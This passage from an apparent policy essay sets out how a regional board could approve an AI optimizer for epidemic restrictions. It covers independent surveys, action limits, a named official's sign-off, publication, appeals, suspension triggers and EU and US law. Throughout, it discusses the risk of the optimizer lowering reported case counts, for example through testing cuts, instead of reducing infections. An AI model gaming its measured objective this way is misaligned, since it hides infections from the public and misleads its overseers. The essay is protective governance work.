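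Some actions, such as a stricter isolation rule without sick pay, change testing indirectly. Banning such a rule would exclude a measure that might work, so the approving body has to rely on the survey to detect any effect on testing.

The permission should also limit what the system can recommend about restrictions. It should list the permitted measures, how much each may change in a week and when each one expires. These limits contain the damage from an error in the simulator. Training can also penalize unfamiliar behaviour, but the legal limits still apply if that penalty fails to prevent it.

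A limit on the pace of change can also do harm. Suppose restrictions run from stage 0 to stage 4 and the system may raise them by at most one stage a week. If it recommends stage 1 today, it can't recommend stage 4 for another three weeks. If infections double every week and the lower stages do little to slow them, they will have grown eightfold by then. The limit should therefore apply only to the system, and officials should remain free to raise restrictions faster on their own authority.

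### A named official who can refuse

One named official should decide on each recommendation, with a named deputy for absences, because when a committee approves advice, its members can each assume that someone else checked it. The official also needs real power to refuse, so refusing must not require more work or carry more personal risk than accepting. Both decisions should need a written justification, because a busy official will refuse less often if only refusals need one.

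Human sign-off is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because people who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to check it less carefully, a habit known as automation bias. Time pressure makes this worse, since an official with three hours to review advice for 24 regions has seven and a half minutes for each.

Requiring an official's sign-off can also block useful recommendations. Suppose 5 of every 100 recommendations are harmful and the rest are useful, and the official refuses 40% of the harmful ones and 10% of the useful ones. The official stops two harmful recommendations and nine or ten useful ones. With these invented figures, the review is worthwhile only if following a harmful recommendation does at least nearly five times as much damage as refusing a useful one.

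More time and better training won't help if the official also benefits from lower reported case counts. A health director whose job depends on keeping those counts low has a reason to approve a testing cut, even if they understand exactly what it does. The approving body should check the official's targets, bonuses and chain of command before accepting the official as a safeguard.

The measuring body can also measure how well the official reviews advice. Before seeing a recommendation, the official records what they would do without it. During a rehearsal, the measuring body adds some recommendations it knows are wrong, such as one calculated from a file that is missing half the laboratories. If the official accepts eight out of ten of these, the approving body shouldn't count sign-off as much protection. Officials need to know that the rehearsal will contain errors, but not which recommendations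 are wrong.

### Publishing reasons and hearing appeals

The department should publish each recommendation, the data behind it, the official's decision and the reasons on the day the decision takes effect. If it waits until the end of the year, it can choose which weeks to describe. With a same-day record, outside researchers can rerun the calculation and see whether officials follow the system only when its advice is convenient.

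Publication has drawbacks. Counts for very small areas may identify patients, so the department has to combine them. An early announcement of a closure may send people to bars the night before. A local health office can also use a published threshold to work out how many reports it would have to delay to stay below it, which is another reason to base thresholds on data the office doesn't control.

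People affected by a recommendation need a way to challenge it. A restaurant owner might dispute the choice to close restaurants, while a mayor might point out that the town's figures include a backlog from last month, which someone can check quickly. If a closure lasts two weeks and an appeal takes six, the appeal can't correct the error in time. The approving body could require a panel outside the department to answer complaints about data errors within three working days, and send disagreements about the objective to the elected officials who chose it.

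### When to suspend the system

The most important warning sign is a fall in reported cases while infections or deaths rise, but a rule that suspended the system whenever this happened would suspend it after many successful interventions. Deaths trail infections by almost a month, so they keep rising for weeks after infections peak. Survey prevalence can also keep rising for a short time, because people continue to test positive after they catch the virus. The measuring body must therefore line up the dates, comparing this week's deaths with cases from about four weeks earlier.

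A better trigger is a fall in the ascertainment rate, with infections estimated from the survey. Suppose a region of two million people reports 10,000 cases a week, and a survey of 5,000 people finds 100 positives. With the same test sensitivity and duration of infection as before, that implies about 25,300 infections a week and an ascertainment rate of 40%. If cases later fall to 7,000 a week and the survey finds 105 positives, the rate is 26%, about a third lower, so the drop in cases probably doesn't reflect fewer infections.

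If the trigger is a fall of 30% between two such surveys, chance alone would set it off about 0.6% of the time. With a survey every two weeks, that means one false alarm roughly every seven years. A true halving of ascertainment would set it off about 99% of the time. (These figures treat the 5,000 people as independent. Testing several members of a household would make the estimates less precise.)

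This trigger could miss a gradual decline. If ascertainment fell by 10% from each survey to the next, no single comparison would be likely to show a 30% drop, although the rate would be down by about a third after four surveys. The measuring body should therefore also compare each survey with the average of the first few. Neither comparison works well when prevalence is very low. At 0.2%, the survey would find only about ten positives, and about one comparison in five would give a false alarm. The measuring body would then have to combine several rounds and rely more on the minimum number of tests.

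The trigger should apply whether or not anyone acted dishonestly. An unintended fall in the share of infections that are reported, like the one in the United States when Omicron arrived, would mislead an optimizer just as much as a deliberate one.

Other events should also suspend the system:

- Testing falls below the agreed minimum.
- Laboratory data are missing for two weeks in a row.
- The operator changes the model or its weights without permission.
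- Survey results fall outside the system's own 90% forecast range in at least three of six rounds, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the ranges were accurate and the rounds independent.

The measuring body should be able to suspend the system without asking the department. Suspension must not end every restriction overnight. Current measures could stay in place for up to two weeks while officials switch to a simple rule written in advance, such as one based on hospital admissions.

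### The cost of delay and the case for an optimizer

Every check takes time, and delay is harmful while an epidemic is growing. If infections double every week, a three-day review lets them grow by 35%. Suppose a town has 10,000 infections a week when the system recommends a closure, and the closure would reduce infections by a quarter each week. If the town closed immediately, it would have about 40,000 infections from that point on. Waiting three days would add almost 14,000, and about 93 deaths at England's 2020 fatality ratio, not counting infections during the wait.

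Before an epidemic begins, the approving body can settle the objective, test the system, arrange the survey and appoint the official, leaving only the weekly decision for the emergency. The official should have a deadline of perhaps 24 hours for that decision. If the official misses it, the written fallback rule should apply, because treating silence as consent would remove the human decision when the official is busiest.

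Strict conditions on optimizers can also protect bad policy if officials face no comparable checks. In 2020, the CDC changed its testing guidance and reversed the change within a month, without new evidence. Ministers also look at case charts and weigh health against economic costs, usually without publishing how they weigh them. An optimizer with public weights applies the same rule to every district, and anyone can rerun it when corrected data arrive. Kompella and colleagues' learned policy beat the best fixed rule they tried in simulation, and Eva found more infected travellers than random testing would have.

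These results make the case for an optimizer plausible, but neither shows that one would choose better restrictions than real officials. A published rule that tightens restrictions at certain levels of hospital admissions provides much of the same transparency without machine learning, and it is also consistent and quick. An optimizer should therefore have to outperform a good rule of this kind, as well as the improvised decisions of a government under pressure.

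### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the uses that count as high-risk because of their purpose. The list doesn't include recommending closures or other epidemic measures for a whole population. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so an epidemic optimizer isn't high-risk merely because its advice affects millions of people.

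Three entries come close:

| Entry in Annex III | Probably outside | Probably inside |
|---|---|---|
| 5(a), access to public services | Recommending testing criteria for everyone | Deciding whether a particular person qualifies for a public health service |
| 5(d), emergency services | Forecasting where an outbreak will grow | Recommending where to send ambulances |
| 7(b), health risks of people entering a country | Testing everyone on a flight from a high-risk area | Picking particular travellers for tests |

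Judging by the examples in the guidelines, a border system that flags an incoming group for testing or quarantine is outside the list if it treats every member the same, but inside it if it selects people within the group by their individual features. Eva is harder to classify because it estimated risk by country or region and then chose travellers at random within each group. But the guidelines also cover systems that use group-level indicators to sort identifiable travellers, so a similar system would probably be high-risk today.

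The distinction protects individuals but does not address the danger of optimizing a case count. The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems could apply to a system that wrongly denies one person a health service, but probably not to one that advises a ministry to narrow the testing criteria for a whole country, even though the narrower criteria could hide thousands of infections.

According to the European Commission, human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems, so adding a human decision-maker doesn't by itself take a use off the high-risk list. Components that together influence a decision about an individual also count as one system. A department that connected its closure optimizer to a tool for choosing which residents get treatment could therefore bring the combined system onto the list.

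These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The later date is unlikely to apply to an epidemic optimizer unless it is part of a medical device or similar product.

The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators are likely to follow the Commission's reading. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The Commission can add uses to Annex III through further legislation.

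If the system were classified as high-risk, the Act would require its provider to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias. The Act would not require an independent survey or forbid the operator from controlling the measure of success, so an approving body would have to write those conditions itself.

In the United States, federal rules depend on who uses the system. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for federal decisions with a significant effect on health or safety. It required agencies to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal, though agencies can waive some requirements. An optimizer that drafted national CDC guidance would probably be covered, but a state's system would not.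 This is a large gap, because states and cities ordered most American closures in 2020.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health covers more countries but isn't binding. Its six principles include human autonomy, transparency, accountability and equity. They support publishing reasons and naming a responsible official, but they are too general to set how far ascertainment may fall before a system must stop.

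### Proposals made in 2026

*Transforming Public Health Practice with Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI should work with experts to recommend policies and interventions as well as analyse data. In a commentary described in CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten warn that oversight has fallen behind, with agencies deploying AI tools under fragmented rules and validation standards.

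*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports exploratory research in which AI helped combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. It concludes that such tools still need human oversight before real-world use. Oversight is easier for this narrower task than for policy advice, because a reviewer can compare a summary with the original reports, while an official advised to close schools has no original to check the advice against.

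*Conceptual framework reframes public health AI as a population-level intervention* (2026) describes a broader framework, published in the *International Journal of Public Health*, that would judge these systems as public health interventions across six domains and consider staffing and local governance as well as technical performance. That is the right approach for an optimizer because it could predict reported cases perfectly and still recommend a policy that makes people sicker.

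Agencies can also use practical checklists such as the *AI-GUARD Tool*, which the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) developed with the Inter-American Development Bank. It helps health organizations assess a system's value, risks, governance, human oversight and protection against bias before they introduce it. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* warns that AI can reinforce inequities where data governance and accountability to communities are weak. A region with few test sites in its poorest districts has this problem, because its case count will make those districts look healthier than they are. Agencies can use these general tools to organize an approval, but the approving body still has to ask who can change the count.

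### One proposal from application to decision

Suppose the health department of a region with two million people wants to use an optimizer built by a contractor. Every week it would recommend a level of restrictions and a number of test sites for each of ten districts. About 2% of residents would currently test positive if tested. The table shows the department's proposal and the changes the approving board requires.

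| Condition | Department's proposal | Board's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Contractor weighs reported cases against closures | Regional assembly weighs deaths and severe illness against closures, and publishes the weights |
| Measurement | Department's own case figures | National statistics office surveys 5,000 people every two weeks |
| Control of the count | System chooses the number of test sites | Statistics office sets minimum testing, and the system has no say in testing, definitions or reporting |
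| Limits on actions | Any restriction at any time | One stage of change a week, and each recommendation expires after two weeks |
| Sign-off | Health director, who earns a bonus for low case rates | Chief medical officer, whom the assembly appoints and who has no such bonus |
| Publication | Monthly summary | Data, advice, decision and reasons on the same day |
| Appeal | To the department | Independent panel, with three working days to answer claims of data errors |
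| Suspension | None | A 30% fall in ascertainment, deaths that rise after an apparent fall in cases, or any of the other triggers |

The department objects to the cost of the survey. At the British average of £90 a swab, it would cost £450,000 a round and £11.7 million a year, or almost £6 per resident. The department proposes 2,000 swabs a round instead, but these would yield only about 40 positives, and the 30% trigger would then have roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one false alarm a year. The board keeps the larger survey but agrees to a cheaper postal design if it proves equally reliable.

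The department also suggests that the health director's deputy sign off on recommendations. The board refuses, because the deputy reports to the director and would have reason to protect the director's bonus.

The contractor retrains the system on the new objective and compares it with a published rule based on hospital admissions. In three simulators, the system leads to 8% fewer deaths than the rule for the same amount of closure. In a fourth, where people gradually stop following restrictions, it leads to 5% more deaths because it relies on long closures that no longer work. The board therefore requires a vote of the assembly for any closure longer than six weeks.

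The hardest question is how long to run the system silently before officials see its advice. The department's scientists want twelve weeks. At current infection levels, the region can expect about 170 deaths a week, so if the 8% improvement is real, waiting twelve weeks would mean about 160 more deaths, and waiting six weeks about 80. But the only evidence for the improvement comes from simulators, one of which predicts the opposite. The board chooses six weeks, which is long enough to find problems with data delivery and compare the first four-week forecasts with the survey. In the meantime, the published rule based on admissions guides restrictions.

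The board rejects the original application and approves the amended one. Five districts chosen by lot will start receiving advice after the silent period if the forecasts prove accurate and the chief medical officer catches most of the planted errors. The other five will keep using the admissions rule for comparison. Permission ends after six months unless the board renews it, or earlier if the survey stops.
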